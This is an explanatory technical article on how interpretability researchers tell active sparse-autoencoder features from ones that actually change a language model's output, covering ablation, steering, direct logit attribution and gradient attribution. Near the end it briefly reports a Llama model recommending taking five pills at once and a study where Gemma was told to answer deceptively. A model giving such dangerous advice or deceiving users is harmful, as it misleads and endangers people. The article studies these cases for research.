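# Total logit attribution and integrated gradients: telling features that drive a model's output from features that only activate

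## Features, activations and what it means for a feature to be used

A large language model computes its next word through a long series of operations on vectors that people can't interpret by looking at them. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second, simpler network that rewrites each vector as a combination of "features", chosen from thousands or millions. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a city, a programming error or text in Portuguese. Dozens or hundreds of features are active at each word of a prompt, and many of them have little effect on the answer. Total logit attribution estimates how much each active feature changes the model's score for a given answer, counting every route through the network. Integrated gradients refine that estimate. "Total logit attribution" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Most papers use the terms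 "attribution", "attribution patching" or "an estimate of the total effect".

### From the residual stream to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total at a given token is the residual stream. If x is the residual stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

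x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, weighting each according to a comparison between the two positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Both parts only add to the state, so the state at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier parts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) builds its analysis on this fact.

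After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often track the difference between two logits instead of a single logit.

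### Splitting a state into features

Individual coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept its own direction and keeps the directions nearly perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which computes an activation for each feature from the state h, and a decoder, which adds the features back together:

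a_i = ReLU(w_i · h + c_i)

h = Σ a_i d_i + b + ε

Here w_i is the encoder vector of feature i and c_i is a constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The decoder direction d_i is the same for every input; only its multiplier a_i changes. The vector b is a fixed offset, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the features do not capture. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero.

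These lists of features, called dictionaries, can be very large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in ε, which editing features cannot change. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) therefore treats the accuracy of the reconstruction as a limit on what any feature-level analysis can establish.

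A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Both express the result as a sum of a few active features. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, while an SAE describes the model's state at one point. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector in the space the MLP reads from and a decoder direction in the space it writes to, which links the two without going through the MLP's neurons. Transcoder features seem no less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

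### Active, readable, used

If a_i is above zero, the encoder has detected a certain pattern in the state. This alone doesn't establish that the feature carries usable information or that the model uses that information, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Suppose a prompt in French asks for the sum of 12 and 7, written in digits. A feature for French text is *active* throughout. It is also *readable*, meaning that an observer who saw only this feature could name the language of the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses this property in a classifier that counts the active features associated with each language and picks the language with the highest count. But the feature is not *used* for this output, because the answer is 19 in any language and the model would probably still write 19 with the feature switched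 off.

A feature for French is more likely to matter when the next token is itself a French word. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) took one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time and removed the two leading features specific to a language. The model's loss then rose substantially on text in that language and hardly at all on text in other languages. English was an exception, with almost no change at most layers, possibly because it is mixed up with general concepts and so spread over many features. They also found that most features that fire reliably on text in a language have nothing to do with that language. Many respond to punctuation or whitespace and also fire on random strings of tokens. After filtering those out, they were typically left with fewer than five features per language.

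SAE features can miss information that a model uses, and in the same model they can make information readable at a position where changing it does not affect the output. Qian and Scherrer took cases where Gemma 3 4B translated a sentence well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In the middle layers they found a push towards English output that behaved like a single direction. Adding one fixed vector at layer 16 raised the match with the English reference translation by 29.4 points on a standard scale, compared with 6.7 points a layer earlier, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. In later layers, features clearly separated closely related target languages, but interventions at that token did not change the language the model produced. By then the choice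 of language probably no longer depended on that one position, though the experiment does not settle this.

How often a feature fires is also a weak predictor of whether it matters. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.24 between firing frequency and causal importance across 20 SAEs, and the correlation was negative in three of the four SAE types.

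### Ablation and steering

To find out whether a feature is used one has to change it. Ablation means running the model again with the activation a_i forced to a reference value r, usually zero or the feature's average over some dataset, and letting everything downstream recompute. If m is the quantity of interest, such as a logit, then on input x

effect of feature i = m(x) − m(x | do(a_i = r))

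The "do" notation comes from the study of causality and marks a value set by intervention. A positive result means the feature was raising m. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison with the opposite sign and often takes r from a second prompt, which is called patching. For example, if the first prompt is "The teacher" and the second is "The teachers", m might be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

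The reconstruction error ε complicates this measurement. If one replaces the model's true state with the SAE's reconstruction minus feature i, the output changes because both the feature and ε are missing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, isolate the feature's effect by comparing reconstructions with and without it. Marks and colleagues instead keep ε in the computation as a separate component, which has the advantage of measuring the feature in the original model rather than in a slightly degraded copy. Wong and colleagues use directional ablation, which is less selective than either method because it removes the state's whole component along d_i, including contributions from other features whose directions are not quite perpendicular to d_i.

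Steering means pushing a feature's activation up or down to influence what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum observed value, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Not every feature with a clear meaning steers the model toward that meaning. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no steering effect. Turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Checking only whether the model wrote "primary" more often would have missed this effect.

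Ablation and steering therefore test different things. Ablation measures what a feature contributed on a given prompt, while steering measures what it can do at a strength that ordinary text may never produce, often on prompts where it was otherwise inactive, as in the bridge experiment. A feature may have a strong effect when steered even if it contributed nothing to the model's original output.

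### Direct, indirect and total effects

A feature adds the vector a_i d_i to the residual stream. This vector raises or lowers a logit directly through the unembedding. It also affects the logit indirectly by changing the inputs, and therefore the outputs, of later attention and MLP layers. Ablation measures the total of the direct and indirect effects.

A feature's direct effect on a logit can differ greatly from its total effect. Suppose a feature has activation 3 and writes a direction that raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.5 per unit, so that its direct effect is 1.5. If a later MLP responds to the same direction by lowering that logit by 1.4, the total effect is only 0.1. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this kind of cancellation as a reason not to infer causal importance from a large activation. A feature with no direct effect on the answer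 can also have a large total effect, because it may change a later attention head's queries or make later tokens attend more to its position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can do this without corresponding to any recognisable input or output token.

Papers use these terms differently. Marks and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the entire change in m from setting a feature to another value, because they regard the feature as a mediator between the input and the output. This is the total effect as defined above.

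The common phrase "this feature drives downstream computation" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that changing the feature changes later features, or that changing it changes the final logit, and neither implies the other. A feature might alter dozens of later features whose contributions to the logit cancel, or which affect only the prediction of a later word. A feature in the last layer can change the logit directly, with no later features to alter.

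### Functional for what?

A feature is functional if removing or changing it alters the output, and incidental if it is active but has almost no effect on the output. Both labels apply only for a particular output, set of inputs and reference value, and they depend on the threshold chosen for "almost no effect".

Which features matter depends on the output being measured, as an example from Templeton and colleagues shows. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features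 had little effect. The results for a single prompt also depend on the comparison token. When other tokens replaced "Albany", features broadly related to trivia questions or geography sometimes appeared, and the researchers suspected that these steer the model towards naming a city at all. A feature that raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" equally has no effect on the difference between them.

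Averaging over inputs can make a feature that matters on every prompt seem unimportant. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and found that the resulting changes in the logits seldom lined up along one direction. The changes were mostly scattered in tasks such as copying, where the right answer is whatever word the prompt supplies. If one tracks a single fixed token across such prompts, positive and negative effects can cancel.

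Whether a feature counts as used can depend entirely on the choice of reference value. If a feature activates at about the same strength on all text, setting it to zero may badly damage the model's predictions, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing. Both results are correct, but setting it to zero tests the effect of the feature's presence, while setting it to its average tests the effect of its variation from one prompt to the next. Only the effect of that variation helps explain why the model answered a particular prompt as it did.

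Features can also work together, so one that seems incidental when ablated alone may belong to a group that matters. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated several French features at once in Gemma 2 2B, and this damaged French text more than the separate ablations would suggest.

### The cost of ablating everything

With those choices made, ablation gives a clear measurement, but it needs a separate forward pass, a complete run of the model, for each feature at each token position. At 300 active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens would need 30,000 runs for one dictionary at one layer, and Marks and colleagues use dictionaries for the attention, MLP and residual stream of every layer. Zero ablation can skip inactive features because their activations are already zero. If the reference is an average instead, inactive features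 need runs too, and Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million features that fired at least once in their sample.

Researchers therefore measure the effects of a few features and estimate the rest from gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all features at once.

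## Shallow measures: direct contributions and nearest connections

Many of the scores researchers use are simpler than a gradient and follow a feature for only one step, either directly to the logits or to the next component that reads it. Some require only the weights of the model and the dictionary, without a prompt.

### From a feature straight to the logits

The simplest score compares a feature's decoder direction with the unembedding. If u_t is the unembedding column for token t, then

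logit-lens score of feature i for token t = d_i · u_t

A feature's direct contribution to the logit of token t is how much one unit of the feature would raise that logit if no later layer responded to it, ignoring normalisation. The name "logit lens" first referred to applying the unembedding to a whole intermediate state, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. One matrix multiplication scores a feature against every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens often serve as the feature's label. For example, the top tokens for one feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

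The score doesn't include the feature's activation, so it is the same whether the feature is on or off. It also assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer, which isn't always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the whole-state version failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper argues that even where this version seemed to work, the representations of features drift between layers, which makes the output hard to interpret.

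Direct logit attribution adds the activation and the model's final normalisation. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, give a formula for any component that writes to the residual stream. For a feature it becomes

direct contribution of feature i to token t = a_i d_i · [(g/σ) ⊙ (u_t − ū)]

Here σ is the spread of the final residual stream, g is the vector of learned normalisation weights, ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and ū is the average unembedding column over the vocabulary. Subtracting ū means that a feature that raises every logit equally scores zero. One forward pass gives σ and all the activations. The formula treats σ as fixed, although removing a feature would change it a little.

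Only features at the last token of the prompt contribute directly to the next word. The residual stream at an earlier token also goes through the unembedding, but only to predict the token that follows it. In the earlier prompt about Kobe Bryant, a feature that fires only on his name therefore has a direct contribution of zero to "Sacramento", although features for Bryant had some of the largest ablation effects.

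Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, derives the split between direct and indirect effects for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The same algebra works for features. Let r be the rest of the residual stream at the feature's layer, and let R be everything that later layers add to it. Leaving out normalisation, removing a feature at the last token lowers the logit of t by

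a_i (d_i · u_t) + [R(r + a_i d_i) − R(r)] · u_t

Direct logit attribution measures a_i (d_i · u_t) and leaves out the rest of the feature's effect on the logit. The omitted part can cancel the direct contribution, as in the "Paris" example above. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes one way this happens, which it calls erasure.

This 2023 paper describes cases where one component writes a vector into the residual stream, later components read and use it, and another component then erases it by writing its negative. Direct logit attribution assigns the first component a contribution that never reaches the output, and assigns the erasing component the opposite contribution. To find such cases, the paper tracks how much of a component's output b remains in the residual stream x at each later layer, using the ratio x · b / |b|².

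Later layers can also make up for a missing component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token in the original run. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, because other components make up the remaining 0.3. Ablation can also lower the logit difference by more than the direct effect, when later components work less well without the head.

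Even so, direct contributions account for the whole logit. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, every change in a logit arrives through some component's direct effect. But the credit goes to whichever component writes last. Chen and colleagues use a well-studied example in which the small model GPT-2 has to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, others use this to suppress "Bob", and a final group copies "Alice" to the output. Direct logit attribution mainly credits the copying heads, although the choice between the two names depends on the earlier ones.

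### From one feature to the next

The natural measure of the connection between a feature and one in a later layer is the dot product of the first feature's decoder direction with the second feature's encoder vector:

weight from i to j = d_i · w_j

contribution of i to j on this prompt = a_i (d_i · w_j)

Dunefsky and colleagues derived the second formula for transcoder features at the same token. It separates a fixed part, which depends only on the weights, from the activation, which depends on the prompt. Connections between SAE features on either side of an MLP have no fixed part, because the MLP's response to a feature changes with the rest of its input. Two transcoder layers with 16,384 features each have about 268 million possible connections, and one matrix multiplication computes the fixed part of each.

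When a connection runs through an attention head, an earlier token contributes the head's attention to that token times a fixed linear function of the token's state. The formula treats this attention as constant, so it omits any feature that caused the head to attend to that token.

Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied encoder vectors by the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary to find which tokens would directly activate a feature. For one GPT-2 feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European and mostly Polish surnames. They use a feature like this to argue for measures that don't depend on the prompt. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature activates some later feature. An English-surname feature might do the same on another sentence, and there may be sentences in which the Polish-surname feature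 fires and the later one does not. Researchers can find the English connection in the weights without searching for the right sentence. They can't tell from the weights alone when the later feature will fire, because that also depends on its threshold and its other inputs.

For the same reason, a feature with many strong weights may have no effect on an answer. Suppose a feature has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to each of three later features, A, B and C. It then adds 3 to each one's input before the ReLU.

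| Later feature | Input without the feature | Input with it | Change in activation | Change in the answer's logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −8 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | +2 | −1.2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | +3 | +1.2 |

A stays off in both cases. B lowers the answer's logit by 0.6 per unit of activation and C raises it by 0.4, and on this prompt their effects cancel. The feature has three strong connections and changes two later features, but the answer's logit stays the same. If B's input were −8 on another prompt, the same feature would raise the logit by 1.2.

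Counting a feature's strong connections measures how many later features it could affect, and the count depends on the threshold for "strong". Counting the tokens on which two features fire together (co-activations) gives even weaker evidence that one affects the other, because both may be responding to the same word.

### Results from the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng applied these ideas to entire SAE dictionaries for three models. A feature passed their test if the ten tokens with its highest logit-lens scores had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few of its top hundred tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B.

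The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. None of the three measures has a natural gap between features that predict tokens and features that don't, so Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each measure at its median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the share from about 50% to 10% in the Gemma models, and from 33% to 7% in Llama.

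The pattern across layers is much less sensitive to the cutoffs. In Gemma the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama it starts near zero and climbs to more than 50% in the last layer. Liu and Deng then compared encoder vectors with the input embeddings to find features that recognise particular tokens. In Llama these were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Gemma, unlike Llama, uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output. A clean list of top tokens for an early Gemma feature may therefore reflect the word the feature recognises as much as any word it predicts.

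To check the logit-lens scores, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 passing features in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama. They tested each feature on the text that activated it most strongly and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that had failed the logit-lens test and fired at the same place. Ablating the passing features also changed the probabilities over the whole vocabulary much more. However, Liu and Deng matched each pair on the length of the decoder direction, not on activation, and used the text on which the passing feature fired most strongly, so part of the gap may come from stronger activation. The experiment shows that the logit lens can find features that affect a particular token's logit when they fire strongly, but not how large their effect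 is in ordinary text.

The features that failed, about three-quarters of the total, don't favour a tight group of tokens, but they may still affect the output through attention. An attention head compares a query from one token with a key from another, and attends more where they match. Liu and Deng projected each decoder direction into the queries and keys of the next layer's heads, and simulated how much attention each feature would give to every other feature in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten other features. They called a feature a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average.

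By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama. Key hubs were rarer, at 6%, 3% and 1% respectively. In both Gemma models, features that failed the token test tended to have stronger attention connections than those that passed. In Llama's early layers, the tendency was reversed for features that recognise input tokens.

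When Liu and Deng ablated query specialists, the next layer's attention changed by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they ablated comparison features. For key hubs, it changed 9 to 37 times as much. Here too, they didn't match the features for activation, and the absolute effects were sometimes small. Ablating a key hub typically changed the average attention it received from later tokens by around 0.001 or less.

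These results show that many features can redirect attention, but not which ones matter for an answer. The simulation makes each feature compete with the whole dictionary of 16,384 or 32,768 features, though only a few hundred might be active on a real token. It covers only the next layer, so it misses features that a head reads several layers later. It can also miss a concept that a larger dictionary has split between two features, because each then carries only part of the connection. This may be one reason for Llama's low figures. The attention experiments don't measure whether the change in attention reached the logits.

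### Effects on distant tokens and later layers

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the usual ways of labelling a feature have a "locality bias". Researchers typically look at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and at its top logit-lens tokens. Both methods focus on the token where the feature fires, but the causes of its activation may be much earlier in the text and its effects much later.

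Arora and colleagues measured this in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than in SAE features. They took 128 random neurons from each layer and used gradients to trace each neuron's strongest activations back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. They then estimated how much every neuron contributed to the logit of the actual next token in 100 documents, and found the top neuron in each layer. In the lowest layer, the top neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time, where direct logit attribution would have given it a score of zero.

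These numbers exclude the marker at the start of each text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. They are also estimates, and because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it misses neurons that act by changing where the model attends. SAE features may be more or less local than neurons, but like neurons, they have no direct route to the output from an earlier token.

In one experiment with a harmful prompt, a user complains about "ridiculous" diet advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues grouped neurons with similar causes and effects into 20 clusters and changed one cluster at a time. Without any changes, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous"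 raised it to 90%. Both words come well before the answer, so logit-lens scores at those words would be a poor guide to these effects. But the researchers changed the neurons at every token, so some of the effect may have come from elsewhere in the text. Switching off the "pills" cluster also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

Layer depth matters as well as distance in the text. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million SAE features from six models. They ablated only single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. They chose these with a shallow measure that required a feature's decoder direction to match one token's embedding much better than any other. They removed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the logit of its token. In 178 of 208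 tests, each covering one layer of one SAE set, the logit fell significantly more than it did for control features.

The effect of ablating a feature on the final logit grew with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, with the Gemma Scope SAEs, the logit dropped by an average of 0.020 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 for those in the last quarter. But across two Gemma models, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total change in later layers' logit-lens readings as late ablations did. Cho and colleagues conclude that removing an early feature mainly disturbs the layers that follow, while removing a late one changes the output directly.

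That is a plausible reading, but the measurements don't fully separate the two routes. The change in the final logit is a total effect, and the study infers that it is direct in late layers because subsequent layers aren't disrupted. An early feature has more later layers to disrupt, which by itself would increase the total disruption. The final measurement also covers only the logit of the token the feature responds to, at positions where the model has just read that token and is predicting the next one. Removing an early feature for "bank" may barely change the logit of "bank" while changing the logit of whichever word comes next.

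A feature's decoder direction can also point clearly to one token even when ablating the feature has little effect on that token's logit. Ablation moved the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, but for only 13% of ordinary noun features. In the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, about 70% of single-token features exceeded that threshold. These effects are mostly much smaller than those in Liu and Deng, probably in part because Cho and colleagues averaged over ordinary text instead of choosing the text on which each feature activates most strongly.

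Other features in the same layer can also promote the same token. After an ablation, the logit lens at that layer ranked the token about as high as before in 96% to 98% of cases for the two sets of Llama Scope SAEs, and in 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope in the Gemma 2 models. Single-token features also almost never fire together. Two of them were both active on less than 0.1% of the tokens on which either was active. Counting co-activations within this group would therefore give every feature a score near zero, including those whose removal clearly lowers a logit.

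### When one step is enough

Shallow measures make it easy to cover many features. The logit lens and the weight connections need no text, so they can cover every feature in a dictionary, including rare ones that a sample of text might not activate. Direct logit attribution covers every active feature with one forward pass.

Measures based only on weights also support claims about every prompt. If d_i · w_j is zero, feature i cannot directly change the input of feature j on any prompt, although it may still change it indirectly, through components between them. An experiment on a thousand prompts could show only that the connection didn't appear in those prompts.

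They are also exact for what they measure. If σ is held at its observed value, the direct contributions of everything written to the last token's residual stream, including the reconstruction error and the fixed offsets, add up to the logit relative to the vocabulary average. When transcoders replace a model's MLPs, the contributions to a feature's input add up in the same way. Researchers build attribution graphs by chaining these one-step connections into longer paths.

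For a feature in the residual stream after the last layer, the direct contribution is the whole effect, apart from the change in normalisation. A feature in an earlier layer also affects the output through the layers after it, so its direct contribution may be a small part of its total effect or have the opposite sign.

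## Total attribution: one gradient that sums every path to the logits

Total logit attribution estimates the effect of ablating each feature, for all features at once. It multiplies the rate at which the logit changes with each feature's activation by the amount of activation an ablation would remove.

### The score

Let F be the target, meaning the logit or other quantity to explain, and let a_i' be the reference activation. (These are the m and r of the earlier formula for ablation.) The score is

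attribution of feature i = (a_i − a_i') × dF/da_i

If F were linear in a_i, this would equal the ablation effect exactly. Otherwise it is an approximation, because it uses the slope at the actual activation for the whole distance to the reference.

The slope comes from the way features build up the state. Since h = Σ a_i d_i + b + ε, raising a_i by a small amount moves h by that amount along d_i. With the reconstruction error ε and the other features fixed,

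dF/da_i = d_i · ∇_h F

Here ∇_h F is the gradient of F at that layer and token. Each entry gives the change in F per unit change in one coordinate of h. The formula resembles the logit-lens score d_i · u_t, with the gradient in place of the unembedding column. Unlike the column, the gradient depends on the prompt, the token position and the layer.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write the same quantity more generally as the dot product of an edit to the state and the gradient of the output. Ablating a feature at every token changes the state by −a_i d_i at each one, so the score for the whole prompt is the sum of the scores at the separate tokens. The SAE's encoder determines the size of the edit but is not part of the gradient calculation. This is convenient because many SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which jumps from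 zero to a positive value at a threshold and has no useful derivative there.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the feature activations at every token.
2. Run one backward pass from F, which gives ∇_h F at every layer and token.
3. For each feature at each token, compute d_i · ∇_h F and multiply it by a_i − a_i'.

If the reference activations come from a second prompt, the model has to run on that prompt too. One backward pass covers the dictionaries at all layers but only one target, whereas the logit lens covers the whole vocabulary.

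### Why one gradient covers every path

The chain rule explains why a single gradient can account for routes that nobody has listed. Take any variable v inside the network, and let w run over the variables that use v directly as an input. Then

dF/dv = Σ_w (∂w/∂v) × (dF/dw)

The same formula applies to each dF/dw, and then to the variables that use w, until every chain ends at F. Substituting all the way through gives

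dF/da_i = Σ (over paths from a_i to F) Π (over steps v → w in the path) ∂w/∂v

So the gradient is a sum with one term per path, and each term is the product of the local derivatives along that path.

In a transformer one can write the terms out. Suppose that only two parts come after the feature's layer, say one attention layer and one MLP, and leave out the final normalisation. Let J_1 and J_2 be the matrices of derivatives of each part's output with respect to its input. Because each part adds its output to the residual stream, a small change passes through the first part as I + J_1 and through the second as I + J_2, where I is the identity matrix and stands for the residual stream itself. For the logit of token t at the last position,

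dF/da_i = u_t · (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i

= u_t · d_i + u_t · J_1 d_i + u_t · J_2 d_i + u_t · J_2 J_1 d_i

The term u_t · d_i is the logit-lens score, which measures the direct path, the only one that direct logit attribution follows. The other terms measure the paths through the attention layer alone, through the MLP alone, and through both in turn. Each additional attention layer or MLP doubles the number of terms. A feature with 13 layers above it has 26 of these parts above it, so it has 2²⁶ paths, about 67 million, before splitting the parts into separate heads, neurons and tokens.

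A backward pass sums over these routes without listing them. It starts at F and works down, and at each layer it keeps only one gradient vector per token, which already contains the sum over all routes from that layer up to F. The whole pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

The attention derivatives connect different tokens, so a feature on an early word can get a nonzero score for a logit at the end of the prompt, even though its direct contribution to that logit is zero by definition. They also account for changes in the attention weights, which the one-step formulas hold constant.

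Paths of opposite sign offset each other in the sum. In the earlier "Paris" example, if the later MLP responds in proportion to the feature, gradient times activation gives 0.1, the same as ablation.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Few parts of a real model respond in exact proportion. The simplest case where the estimate goes wrong has one feature a, one later unit b and one logit:

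b = ReLU(2a − 1)

logit = 0.2a + 1.5b

Let a = 1, with a reference of 0. Then b = 1 and the logit is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. Setting a to 0 makes the input to b negative, so b = 0 and the logit is 0. The true ablation effect is therefore 1.7.

The direct contribution counts only the term 0.2a and gives 0.2. It misses the route through b, which supplies 1.5 of the 1.7.

The gradient has one term for each path. The direct path contributes 0.2. On the path through b, the logit changes by 1.5 per unit of b, and b changes by 2 per unit of a as long as b is on, so this path contributes 3. The gradient is therefore 3.2, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 1 − 0, gives an attribution of 3.2. The score includes the main path but makes the feature look almost twice as important as it is.

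The error arises because b switches off halfway. As a falls from 1 to 0.5, the logit falls at a rate of 3.2, from 1.7 to 0.1. Below 0.5, b is off and the logit falls at a rate of only 0.2. The gradient at a = 1 doesn't capture this change in slope, whereas integrated gradients recover exactly 1.7 by averaging the slope from a = 0 to a = 1. The gradient estimate is exact for smaller changes that leave b on, such as lowering a from 1 to 0.9, which reduces the logit by 0.32.

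The error comes from the constant −1. If b were ReLU(2a), the logit would be 3.2a for every positive a, and ablation and attribution would both give 3.2. With the constant, the feature has no effect through b until 2a exceeds 1, but attribution multiplies the local slope by the full activation, so it also counts the part below that threshold.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, adds that the change in activation must not only be small but also correspond to a meaningful change in the model's original state. It recommends treating high scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. In the toy network, shortlisting features by direct contribution might have dropped feature a before any such check, while its score of 3.2 would have kept it in.

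### From attribution patching to features

The approximation is older than sparse autoencoders. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) credit it to Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017, who wanted to reduce the computation needed to run image-recognition networks. They also credit Neel Nanda, who applied it to language models in 2022 under the name attribution patching.

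Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* approximates the effect with less compute, using the prompts "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". It estimates the effect of patching any activation by multiplying the activation's difference between the two runs by the gradient in the run that receives the patch. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than separate patches. The reduction is far larger for individual neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

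Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small. They agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but badly for the first MLP and for whole residual-stream vectors. He had expected this because a linear approximation should work best for small changes. He describes attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, where missing an important component does more harm than flagging an unimportant one. Kramár and colleagues also use it this way. They sort components by the size of the estimate and then run real patches in that order, which removes the false positives.

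*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) extended the method from single components to the connections between them. Marks and colleagues then applied it to SAE features. They score the reconstruction errors as well as the features, and use a reference of zero when they have no second prompt. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, the estimates were accurate for most features and errors, but too low in the first MLP and in the early layers of the residual stream. Nanda's estimates did badly in much the same places.

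A single feature is usually a small part of the state, which should make the approximation more accurate. Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Getting the sign right is a weaker test than getting the size right, and the gradient estimate would also have the right sign in the toy network.

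### What could change the output and what did

Some researchers rank features by the gradient alone. The gradient d_i · ∇_h F gives the change in F per unit of activation added, whether or not the feature is on, so it suits questions about steering. Multiplying the gradient by a_i − a_i' estimates how much the feature's present activation contributed, compared with the reference, which suits questions about ablation. With a reference of zero, this product is zero for an inactive feature, however large its gradient.

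Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use the gradient alone. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and ranked 16,384 SAE features by the average size of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. The correlation between this ranking and the features' average activation was only 0.07. A highly ranked feature could therefore be one that rarely fires on these prompts. Ablating such a feature would do almost nothing, though adding it might well change the answer.

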